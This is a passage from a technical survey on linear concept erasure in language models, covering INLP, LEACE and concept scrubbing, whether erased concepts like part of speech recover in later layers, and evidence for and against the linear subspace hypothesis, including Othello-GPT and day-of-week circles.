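When the word was visible, later layers recovered much of the information about coarse part of speech that had been erased from early layers. After the researchers erased it at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored between 5.72 and 12.69 points below normal. Normal accuracy is above 80 per cent at every layer, so these probes must have scored at least 67 per cent, compared with 31.76 per cent for always guessing the most common tag. After erasures in the upper layers, the shortfall was larger, between 16.57 and 46.39 points.

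The number of layers left after an erasure probably doesn't fully explain the difference. An erasure near the top leaves fewer layers in which the information could return, but in the masked version the pattern was reversed, and part of speech was harder to recover after erasures in the lower layers. After an erasure at layer 2, probes on the ten remaining layers scored only 32.7 to 42.1 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for a probe on the last layer of the unedited model.

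With words visible, the other three concepts were all harder to recover after erasures in the upper layers, but with words masked, they followed different patterns. Named-entity type was harder to recover after erasures in the lower layers, and phrase beginnings were harder to recover after erasures in the upper layers. Phrase ends were easiest to recover after erasures in the middle layers. Named-entity type is also a poor concept for measuring recovery because about 86 per cent of tokens share one label. A probe on the unedited last layer scores 90.7 per cent in the masked version, so losing the concept completely would lower that score by less than five points.

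Elazar and colleagues were cautious about these results. They noted that INLP only approximates removing a concept, because it removes only linear information and a probe can use anything that happens to correlate with the label. They also warned against comparing the masked and visible versions directly, since INLP deleted different numbers of dimensions in each. They left open whether recovery is related to how the layers use the information.

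The measured recovery could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the shortfalls are measured against the unedited model rather than a model with equally many random directions deleted. Erasing coarse part of speech at the last layer required deleting about 250 directions, which may lower a later probe's accuracy for reasons unrelated to part of speech. The measured recovery could also be too high, because INLP stopped once its probe came within one point of the majority rate, and a little linear information may have survived for later layers to amplify.

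The layers where erasing a concept most harms word prediction are partly those from which the concept recovers least. Erasing part of speech did the most harm at layer 11 in the visible version, where word prediction fell by 41 points, and at layer 3, its neighbours and layer 12 in the masked version. In both versions, the harm was large in the region from which part of speech recovered least. Phrase ends did not fit this pattern in the masked version, where erasing them did the most harm at layer 6 although they recovered best from erasures in the middle layers.

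### Smaller edits

In *LEACE*, the visible version is rerun for part of speech, editing one layer at a time and deleting only 17 dimensions instead of INLP's 360. Up to layer 8, the erasure changed BERT's accuracy and loss only mildly, and its effect was largest at layer 11. This agrees with the peak Elazar and colleagues had found, but when Belrose and colleagues ran INLP themselves, its effect peaked at layer 6. They argue that one can hardly attribute the effect of deleting hundreds of dimensions to part of speech.

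Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) confirmed the suspicion in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They repeated the word-prediction experiments for three of the concepts and matched each method with its own random control. Without edits, accuracy in the visible version was 94.12 per cent.

| Concept erased | INLP (%) | Random control for INLP (%) | LEACE (%) | Random control for LEACE (%) |
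|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 | 90.21 | 90.18 | 93.95 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 | 4.86 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Grammatical relation | 8.74 | 4.67 | 86.82 | 93.71 |

For two of the three concepts, random deletions did more harm than INLP, so INLP's damage there isn't evidence that BERT uses the concept. LEACE always did more harm than its control, but far less than INLP. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 4 points with LEACE and 21 with INLP. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back, accuracy after LEACE rose to almost 97 per cent for every concept. After INLP, it reached only 87 per cent for grammatical relations.

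Neither study reports probes on later layers. The mild effect of early LEACE erasures could mean that part-of-speech information returned before the output, or that BERT hardly needed that information.

More recently, Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, applied LEACE at each of BERT's 12 layers to three other concepts, negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Billa measured the distance between the representations of minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the concept. Deleting the negation direction shrank this distance by about 3 per cent at layers 3 and 6, 7 per cent at layer 9 and 10 per cent at layer 11, while random deletions hardly changed it. Sentiment and entailment also shrank more at layers 9 and 11 than at layers 3 and 6. A single direction therefore accounts for more of the difference late in the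 network, which would help to explain why late erasures do more harm. Billa presents the analysis only as supporting evidence, and three of eleven checks on whether the erasures were specific to their concepts failed. Billa also didn't use probes on later layers, so the analysis doesn't measure recovery.

### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept once doesn't keep it out of the rest of the computation if later layers can recover it. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed *concept scrubbing*, which erases the concept at every layer. INLP is unsuitable for this because it removes so much at each layer that the model's output becomes gibberish.

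LEACE erasers fitted to each layer of the clean model can fail when they are all switched on together. Each edit changes the representations that later layers receive, but the later erasers were fitted to the unedited ones. In the earlier example, class 0 is at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and class 1 is at $(2,3)$ and $(2,-3)$. Suppose the next layer turns each point $(x,y)$ into $(x,|y|)$. In the clean model, that layer outputs $(0,1)$ for class 0 and $(2,3)$ for class 1. An eraser fitted there deletes the diagonal direction $(1,1)$ and correctly moves both classes to the same point, $(1,2)$.

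With the first eraser on, however, $x$ is 1 for every point, and the classes are at $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$ in the next layer. They now differ along $(0,1)$, but the eraser fitted to the clean model still deletes the direction $(1,1)$. It moves the classes to $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(0.5,2.5)$, which a linear probe can easily tell apart, so the two erasers fail together even though each works on the clean model.

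Concept scrubbing avoids the problem by fitting the erasers in order:

1. Compute the first layer's representations for a large labelled sample.
2. Fit LEACE to them and apply it.
3. Run the layer on the edited representations to get the next layer's.
4. Fit a new eraser to those, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

In the example, the second eraser would now see $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$, delete $(0,1)$, and move both classes to $(1,2)$.

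Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every transformer block in seven LLaMA and Pythia language models. They used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and the same number to test the models. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech tags. In one control, they deleted an equal number of random dimensions at every layer. In another, they used SAL (spectral attribute removal), an older linear eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The table shows the models' loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

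| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

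Random deletions barely changed the loss, while scrubbing with LEACE raised it to at least two and a half times its normal value in every model. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded information about part of speech. They attribute the even higher losses under SAL to damage to other features, and note that if they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much part of speech matters to the models.

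LEACE may lead to an overestimate too. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after scrubbing than a baseline that ignores context and predicts every token from its overall frequency. That baseline works without information about the next word's part of speech, so a model that does worse has probably lost more than part of speech, or is receiving representations so unlike those in training that it no longer works properly.

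The experiment measured the model's loss, not how much of the erased information later layers recovered. Scrubbing removes any linear information that has reappeared by the next block's input. But a nonlinear trace can pass through every eraser, and a block can make that trace linear again and use it before the next eraser acts. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) later used scrubbing on translation and semantic-parsing models to test whether they depend on syntax when they handle new combinations of familiar parts. Like the earlier experiment, it evaluated the models' predictions.

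### Evidence from other models

The clearest measurement of recovery after LEACE comes from *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), which examines a transformer that takes images and brightness measurements of galaxies as input. Like BERT, the model has 12 layers and 768-dimensional representations. The study erased the concept of how far a galaxy's light spreads beyond its centre and measured recovery with $R^2$, the share of the variation in a quantity that a linear probe can predict.

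| Point in the network | Unedited $R^2$ | $R^2$ after erasure at block 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| After the attention part of block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 |

The concept returned almost completely after a single attention step, before the next feed-forward part had run. Leftover linear information, which INLP can leave, probably doesn't explain this, because the probe at the edited layer could not detect the concept even on new galaxies. The probe still scored 0.902 after a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels, so the loss at block 1 was specific to the concept.

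However, the probes read the average of a galaxy's token representations, and LEACE's guarantee covered only this average. Individual tokens could still carry linear information about the galaxy's spread, and attention works on individual tokens. The erasure also lowered the $R^2$ of a probe for redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, by 0.105 at the edited layer and by 0.054 at the end of the network. The study does not determine whether the network recomputed the old representation of spread or formed a different one.

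The direct evidence for language models still comes from BERT. There appears to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that erases a concept at one layer of a decoder model, which generates text from left to right, and then tests for the concept in later layers with new probes. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) comes fairly close. It tests LEACE and INLP with new probes in three language models and finds that linear probes do worse on held-out data, but it probes the edited activations themselves, not those in later layers. It also tests a filter that shrinks some directions without deleting them. Average probe accuracy was 0.893 with and without the filter, because a new probe can make up for a smaller coordinate with a larger weight.

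### Self-repair and relearning

Decoder models do compensate for other kinds of damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled one attention layer of a language model, and another layer made up for part of the loss within the same forward pass. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair for single attention heads across ordinary text, though it was noisy and incomplete. These experiments remove a component rather than erase a concept, and they measure the model's output, which can recover without the concept becoming readable again. "Repair" may also be the wrong word, because a single deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on in response to damage from one that always responds in proportion to changes in its input (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026).

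Relearning differs from recovery because it involves further training. In the recovery experiments, the model's weights never change, so any information a probe finds in a later layer must come from the edited representations, unedited positions, or correlations in the text. After retraining, the information can also come from the new training data.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied relearning in three models, including DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They trained the models to recognise named entities, ranked all neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two rounds of retraining. The neurons that responded most to place names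 were originally concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining such neurons were most common two layers earlier. These neurons tended to have responded to related words before. For example, one that originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well.

This recovery shows how quickly a damaged network can relearn a task, but not that information about place names survived the pruning. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model could have learned them again from those. The control also weakens the claim that the pruned neurons were the important ones. In DistilGPT2, a small decoder model, pruning the place-name neurons lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues emphasise that the model recovered more slowly after random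 pruning, but it also had more lost performance to recover.

Retraining on unrelated data is a better test of whether something survived. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies networks trained on logical formulas. The researchers erased individual clauses by changing the weights, then found that fine-tuning on other clauses could bring an erased clause back. The weights consistently moved back along the direction in which the erasure had shifted them. Since the new data did not contain the clause, the network must have retained something of it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) also aims for a permanent change to the weights, one that removes a model's knowledge of a subject such as Harry Potter. INLP and LEACE, as used in the recovery experiments, leave the weights intact, so the network keeps everything it learned about computing the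 concept from its input.

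## The case that concepts lie in linear subspaces

A network can sometimes recompute an erased concept from other information, so recovery in later layers doesn't by itself refute the linear subspace hypothesis. The case for the hypothesis starts with a language model's final step, a linear operation that turns its last representation into a prediction.

### The output layer reads representations linearly

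A language model has an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ in its vocabulary. If $\lambda(x)$ is the last-layer representation of the text $x$, the softmax makes the probability of $y$ proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$. When one word's probability is divided by another's, the constant of proportionality cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

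The model's preference for "queen" over "king" is therefore a linear function of the last representation, however nonlinear the earlier layers are.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, extend this from pairs of words to concepts. Suppose that "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector $g$. Then a single linear probe with weights $g$ gives the model's preference within every pair, up to scale, and deleting the component of $\lambda(x)$ along $g$ makes the odds within every pair even. One line would therefore hold all the information the model uses to choose between the words in each pair. Park and colleagues also prove that steering, by adding a suitable vector to $\lambda(x)$, can raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King"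 over "king", because capitalisation can vary independently of gender.

This works only if the differences are parallel, which is an empirical question. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, including verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and translations between languages. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked how well the pair's own difference lined up with it. For all but one concept, the relation between a thing and its parts, the pairs aligned with the direction much better than random word pairs did, though not perfectly. The vectors could also steer the model. After "Long live the", the model's most probable next word was "king". When the researchers added increasing multiples of the male-to-female vector, "queen" became the most probable word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

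Park and colleagues needed an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, to compute a steering vector from word differences. Training doesn't determine one, because stretching all the output vectors and shrinking the representations to match leaves every prediction unchanged. According to Yao and colleagues, without an inner product, no rule for converting a probe into a steering vector holds under every change of coordinates. Park and colleagues chose an inner product intended to make concepts that can vary independently perpendicular, and found that most unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular. This is weak evidence, and less convincing than the steering results. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't, and Lee and colleagues note that even random vectors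 are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. The same objection applies to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

### Why training might make the differences parallel

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why the differences should be parallel. The paper models text as generated by hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines some of these concepts (royalty) and leaves others open (gender), and each combination of values corresponds to a different next word.

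The first reason concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose that in all of them the model gives the male word the same odds against its female counterpart, whichever pair one looks at. By the formula above,

$$\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{king})-\gamma(\text{queen})\big)=\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{man})-\gamma(\text{woman})\big)$$

for every such context $x$. The two differences must then agree in all the directions that these contexts span. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues concede that it is a strong one for real language.

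Jiang and colleagues give a second reason, based on how gradient descent trains the model. When a context settles the gender, the word of the wrong gender should have a probability of zero. A softmax only approaches zero as the gap between the two words' scores grows without limit, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the two words' vectors. Many directions for this difference would separate the "male" contexts from the "female" ones, but gradient descent converges to the one with the widest margin. Every word pair has to separate the same two groups of contexts, so every pair ends up with the same direction. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of the training problem, in which the model learns about one concept at a time.

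In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the average cosine between the difference vectors for a concept was between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means parallel. In LLaMA-2, directions found by comparing the same sentences in different languages aligned better with the matching word-level directions than with unrelated ones, but the alignment was weaker than in the simulations.

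Both theories cover only the last layer, because $\lambda(x)$ is the vector that the model multiplies by the output vectors. Earlier layers feed into attention or feed-forward blocks, so a nonlinear code there wouldn't harm the prediction if the next block could decode it. Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues list the mismatch with experiments, which favour the middle layers, as an open problem. They add that several of the known nonlinear representations come from the last layer, where the theory applies. Most erasure experiments edit earlier layers too, so the softmax argument doesn't predict their results.

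### How much one line holds

Guerner and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly, by measuring how much of a model's information about a concept lies on one line. Instead of training a probe, they used the model's own next-word probabilities. They split each last-layer representation into a concept part, which lies in the candidate subspace, and a remainder. An ideal subspace meets four criteria:

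- *Erasure*: the remainder carries no information about the concept.
- *Encapsulation*: the concept part on its own carries all the information about the concept.
- *Containment*: once the concept's value is known, the concept part says nothing more about the next word.
- *Stability*: the remainder keeps all the other information about the next word.

The first two together amount to completeness. The last two rule out the trivial answer of taking the whole space, which also contains information unrelated to the concept. Guerner and colleagues pair concept parts and remainders independently before measuring, so that a correlation between a verb's meaning and its number doesn't count as a failure of erasure.

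They used LEACE to find the subspace. They studied verbal number in GPT-2 large and Llama 2 using English Wikipedia sentences, and grammatical gender in a small French GPT-2 using French sentences. Each concept has two values among words that have the property, so each subspace is a line. The ideal value in the table is 1, although estimates can slightly exceed it.

| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
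|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For number, deleting one line out of more than a thousand dimensions removed about three quarters of the information and barely harmed the rest of the prediction. The line alone carried only about half of the original information, and the remainder carried just under a quarter. These shares don't sum to 1 because pairing the parts independently changes the total. The line has about 70 per cent of the information that the parts carry separately for number, and 44 per cent for gender. Guerner and colleagues also tested four kinds of opinion in restaurant reviews, including those on food and noise. Across all concepts and models, the average was 0.64 for erasure and 0.50 for encapsulation.

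The shortfall has at least two possible explanations, and Guerner and colleagues could not tell which was right. LEACE may have found a slightly wrong line, because it learns from data in which grammatical number correlates with other things, or part of the information may be encoded nonlinearly. They attribute the poor result for gender to the French model, which is smaller and had less training data, and report that small English models also did worse on number. The measure would also miss a second copy of the concept that the output layer cannot use, because it counts only information that affects the model's next word.

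The researchers then tried to control the model's choice of verb. They kept the rest of each representation, replaced the concept part with one from a singular or plural context, and checked whether the model preferred the matching form, such as "walks" over "walk". For number, the intervention succeeded almost as often as the unedited models had chosen the correct verb. For French gender, it failed. The success for number shows that the models' predictions depend on the line, which agrees with the evidence from concept scrubbing. But it doesn't show that the line contains all the information about number. Guerner and colleagues conclude that a subspace with a large share of the information is enough for control.

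### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

The Othello model mentioned earlier shows how a linear code can look nonlinear. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the model, Othello-GPT, which learns to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves without seeing a board. Nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from its representations, but linear probes did poorly. The study used a separate nonlinear probe for each of the 64 squares, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), and labelled each square black, white or empty.

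In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours". The table gives probe accuracy in per cent, with layers numbered from 0.

| Probe and labels | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.4 |
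| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.3 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 |

A linear probe did better with the new labels than the nonlinear probe had with the old ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported almost the same result, with accuracy rising from 90.8 to 99.5 per cent across the layers.

The wrong labels would also mislead an erasure experiment. Suppose a simplified code for one occupied square has two coordinates, where $m$ is $+1$ if the piece is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and $t$ is $+1$ if black is to move and $-1$ if white is. Colour then follows the familiar four-point pattern, with black pieces at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and white ones at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. If all four points are equally common, both colours have the mean $(0,0)$, so using LEACE to erase colour changes nothing. A nonlinear probe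 can still read the colour perfectly, and the researcher might conclude that the model encodes it nonlinearly, even though the model has stored two linear features. Completeness also holds, because the plane of $m$ and $t$ contains all the information about colour, although colour has only two values, which would suggest a line.

This defence is risky because researchers can often find some label that a linear probe can read. A new label is convincing only if there is independent evidence that the model uses it, as there is for Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 positions and added vectors from their linear probes to the representations to change the owner of a piece. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. An earlier, more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe averaged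 0.12. Some attention heads also attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits a code organised around "mine" and "yours".

However, the model doesn't rely only on the board state. From about the middle of the game, it often gets the legal moves right in a layer before the probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has a simpler way of finding moves when few empty squares are left.

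### Linear relations are more common for frequent facts

Othello-GPT is a small model of an artificial world. In larger models, which concepts are linear seems to depend heavily on the training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to turn its middle-layer representation of Miles Davis into a final representation that predicts "trumpet". Merullo and colleagues approximated the many nonlinear steps between the two with one matrix and an offset, which they estimated from eight examples of each relation.

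They tested each approximation by using it to edit the subject's representation, for example to make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. A relation's *causality* score is the share of these edits that succeed. They then counted how often the two terms of each fact appeared together in the training data of three models, which meant searching about two trillion tokens for two of them.

The causality score correlated strongly with these joint counts ($r=0.82$), and less strongly with how often the subject ($0.66$) or the object ($0.59$) occurred. Average causality rose above 0.9 once the terms of a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether a model reached its threshold early or late in training made little difference. These are correlations, and three models are too few to establish how the threshold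 depends on size. But the result offers a way to predict where linear structure should appear, which the linear view had lacked.

It also suggests where the view may fail. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but the linear map's causality score was only 44 per cent. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average in the dataset. The model can evidently produce many of these facts even though no single linear map accounts for them, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how it does so.

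A linear map between two representations differs from a subspace that holds a concept, so the thresholds don't apply directly to subspaces. Still, number, gender and part of speech appear in almost every sentence a model processes. If frequency makes linear structure more likely in general, researchers have mostly tested the hypothesis on the concepts most likely to confirm it.

### Room for many features

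Superposition lets a representation hold more concepts than it has dimensions, as the linear view also requires, and Garg and colleagues show how linear probes can still read the features. Suppose that $m$ feature directions are chosen at random and that at most $k$ features are active at once, each with a strength of at most 1. If the overlap between any two directions is below $\varepsilon/k$, the other active features together change a linear reading of one feature by less than $\varepsilon$. Random directions overlap this little once the number of dimensions reaches some multiple of $k^2\log m$. Squaring the number of features therefore only doubles the dimensions required.

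As noted earlier, linear reading needs nearly this many dimensions no matter how the directions are arranged, and adding an activation function to the probe barely reduces the number. These results show that a linear code can represent a huge number of concepts, but not that training produces such a code.

Garg and colleagues also prove that an accurate probe for a feature must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but can also be nearly perpendicular to the feature's own direction if the vectors involved are long enough. In that case, a round of INLP, which removes the probe's direction, would leave most of the feature in place. Some of INLP's failures could therefore come from removing the wrong direction rather than from nonlinear encoding.

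### Can a readable subspace hold everything?

Most of this evidence concerns whether a concept can be read from a subspace and whether the model uses it there, while the linear subspace hypothesis is that the subspace contains all of the model's information about the concept. Probing and steering can both succeed along one line even if the model keeps a second copy of that information elsewhere, as in the earlier example.

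The best reply is that completeness follows from Elhage and colleagues' additive picture of representations, given one further assumption. Write the sum as

$$h=z_1a_1+z_2a_2+\dots+z_ma_m,$$

where feature $i$ has strength $z_i$ and direction $a_i$, and suppose that $z_i$ is statistically independent of all the other strengths. Projecting out $a_i$ removes the term $z_ia_i$ entirely. What is left depends only on the other features, so no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can use it to learn anything about $z_i$. LEACE achieves the same thing. If $z_i$ is 0 or 1, the difference between the class means is exactly $a_i$, so LEACE finds the right direction from labelled examples alone.

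According to this argument, information survives linear erasure because the concept correlates with other features, the model stores it in more than one feature, or the representation isn't a sum of this kind. The first two explanations are consistent with the linear view, since a correlated feature isn't a copy of the concept, and a model with several copies may need a larger subspace, but still a linear one. Only the third would mean that the additive picture fails. Vargas and Cotterell's comparison of linear and nonlinear methods for removing gender bias gave early support for the view that such failures are rare, though only for word embeddings.

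A defender of the linear view also has to explain where information comes from when it returns in later layers after a successful LEACE erasure. For part of speech, an obvious possible source is the identity of the word. "Rotate" is probably a verb, and deleting the directions for part of speech needn't delete the word itself. This would explain why BERT recovered so much part-of-speech information after early erasures when the word was visible, and so little after an erasure at layer 2 when it was masked. With masked words, though, recovery was better after erasures in the upper layers. Word identity explains that result only if BERT can already predict the missing word well by those layers. The information could also come from tokens that the erasure didn't edit or from redundant subspaces that it missed.

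If any of these explanations is right, removing the source it proposes should reduce recovery of the concept. Evidence against all of them would be a nonlinear classifier that could recover the concept at the edited layer, before any further computation, after researchers had accounted for correlated features and extra linear copies.

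## The case that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly

Neural networks store some concepts in shapes that no single direction can describe, including circles, helices, rippled curves and nested layers. Most of these shapes, though often cited as counterexamples to the linear view, contradict only the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that each feature is one direction. Linear erasure can delete the plane containing a circle just as it can delete a line. Evidence counts against the linear subspace hypothesis only if it shows that information about a concept survives no matter which small subspace is deleted.

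### Days and months on a circle

Any two unrelated directions span a plane, so a plane alone doesn't make a two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would therefore be two features if they varied independently. A circle is irreducible because its points satisfy $x^2+y^2=1$, so knowing one coordinate restricts the other to at most two values.

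To find such features, the researchers grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in calendar order. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. But the researchers found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

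They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 managed only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too. In the two larger models, the researchers changed the day or month as follows:

1. Reduce the representations of the day's token to five principal components, and fit a linear probe that maps each day to its place on a circle.
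2. Replace the day's point on the circle with the point for another day.
3. Set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average over all prompts.
4. Run the remaining layers, and measure how far the model's preference shifts from the old answer to the new one.

In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole representation. Because the third step removes everything else that distinguishes the days, the plane must carry nearly all the information about the day that the model needs to answer. This is good evidence for the subspace hypothesis, at least for this task. Engels and colleagues themselves describe their features as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

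### What LEACE deletes from a circle

Suppose a model places seven equally common days at equal distances on a circle of radius 1 and encodes the day nowhere else. Rotate the circle so that the weekend straddles the horizontal axis:

| Day | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 0.90 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Monday | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | −0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −1.00 | 0.00 |
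| Thursday | −0.62 | −0.78 |
| Friday | 0.22 | −0.97 |

If the labels are the seven days, each class mean is that day's point. The differences between the means span the plane, so LEACE deletes both dimensions and moves every day to the centre. No classifier, linear or nonlinear, can then tell the days apart. Erasing seven classes can require deleting as many as six dimensions, but here it requires only two.

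Now suppose the only label is "weekend" or "weekday". The class means are $(0.90,0)$ and $(-0.36,0)$, which differ only in $x$. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so LEACE is an orthogonal projection that deletes $x$ and leaves $y$ unchanged. This linearly guards the label. But weekend days are at $y=\pm0.43$, and weekdays are at $0$, $\pm0.78$ and $\pm0.97$, so the rule "weekend if $|y|$ is between 0.2 and 0.6" still classifies all seven days correctly.

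What survives erasure therefore depends on the labels. If the weekdays were split into Monday–Wednesday and Thursday–Friday, the three class means would not lie on one line, so LEACE would delete the whole plane, including all the information about the weekend. A researcher who finds a nonlinear trace of a two-valued concept should try finer labels before concluding that no small subspace contains it.

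In this example, completeness also depends on how many dimensions the subspace may have. Guerner and colleagues' rule allows a two-valued concept only one, but deleting any one line from this plane leaves some information about the weekend. Completeness therefore fails for a line but holds for the plane, as it did for the colour of an Othello piece.

Real representations are noisier. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, collected 16-token excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day, and projected Llama-3.1-8B's representations of the last token into the plane of the circle. The representations of a given day typically lay 0.65 radii from their average. If this scatter is bell-shaped and equal in all directions, its standard deviation along $y$ is about 0.46, which is more than the gap between $0.43$ and $0.78$. After the erasure, no classifier using only $y$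 could then be more accurate than one that always answers "weekday".

Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. On the same assumptions, the best classifier would then be right about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for always answering "weekday". But to reach that accuracy, it would have to estimate the shift from the rest of the vector.

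### Seven spokes

Engels and colleagues had also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's representation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might encode time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect in Llama, but stating a clock time moved the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did.

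The model also doesn't seem to use the small shifts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's representation halfway to its neighbour's changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model evidently encodes the time of day outside the plane.

When the researchers moved a representation around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Prompts that expressed doubt, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", had representations closer to the centre, on the line from the centre to one of the two days, rather than on the arc between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle behaves like seven separate states. They note that this is one example, that days are already a discrete concept,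 and that the scores for the names of the days partly explain the pattern in the model's responses.

If they are right, the circle is a weaker counterexample to one-dimensional features than it looks. It could be described as seven directions in a plane, one for each day, with the vector's length representing confidence. "Monday" would then be a single direction, though "day of the week" would not. Both descriptions put the information in the same plane, so the subspace hypothesis doesn't depend on which is correct.

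### Helices and curves for quantities

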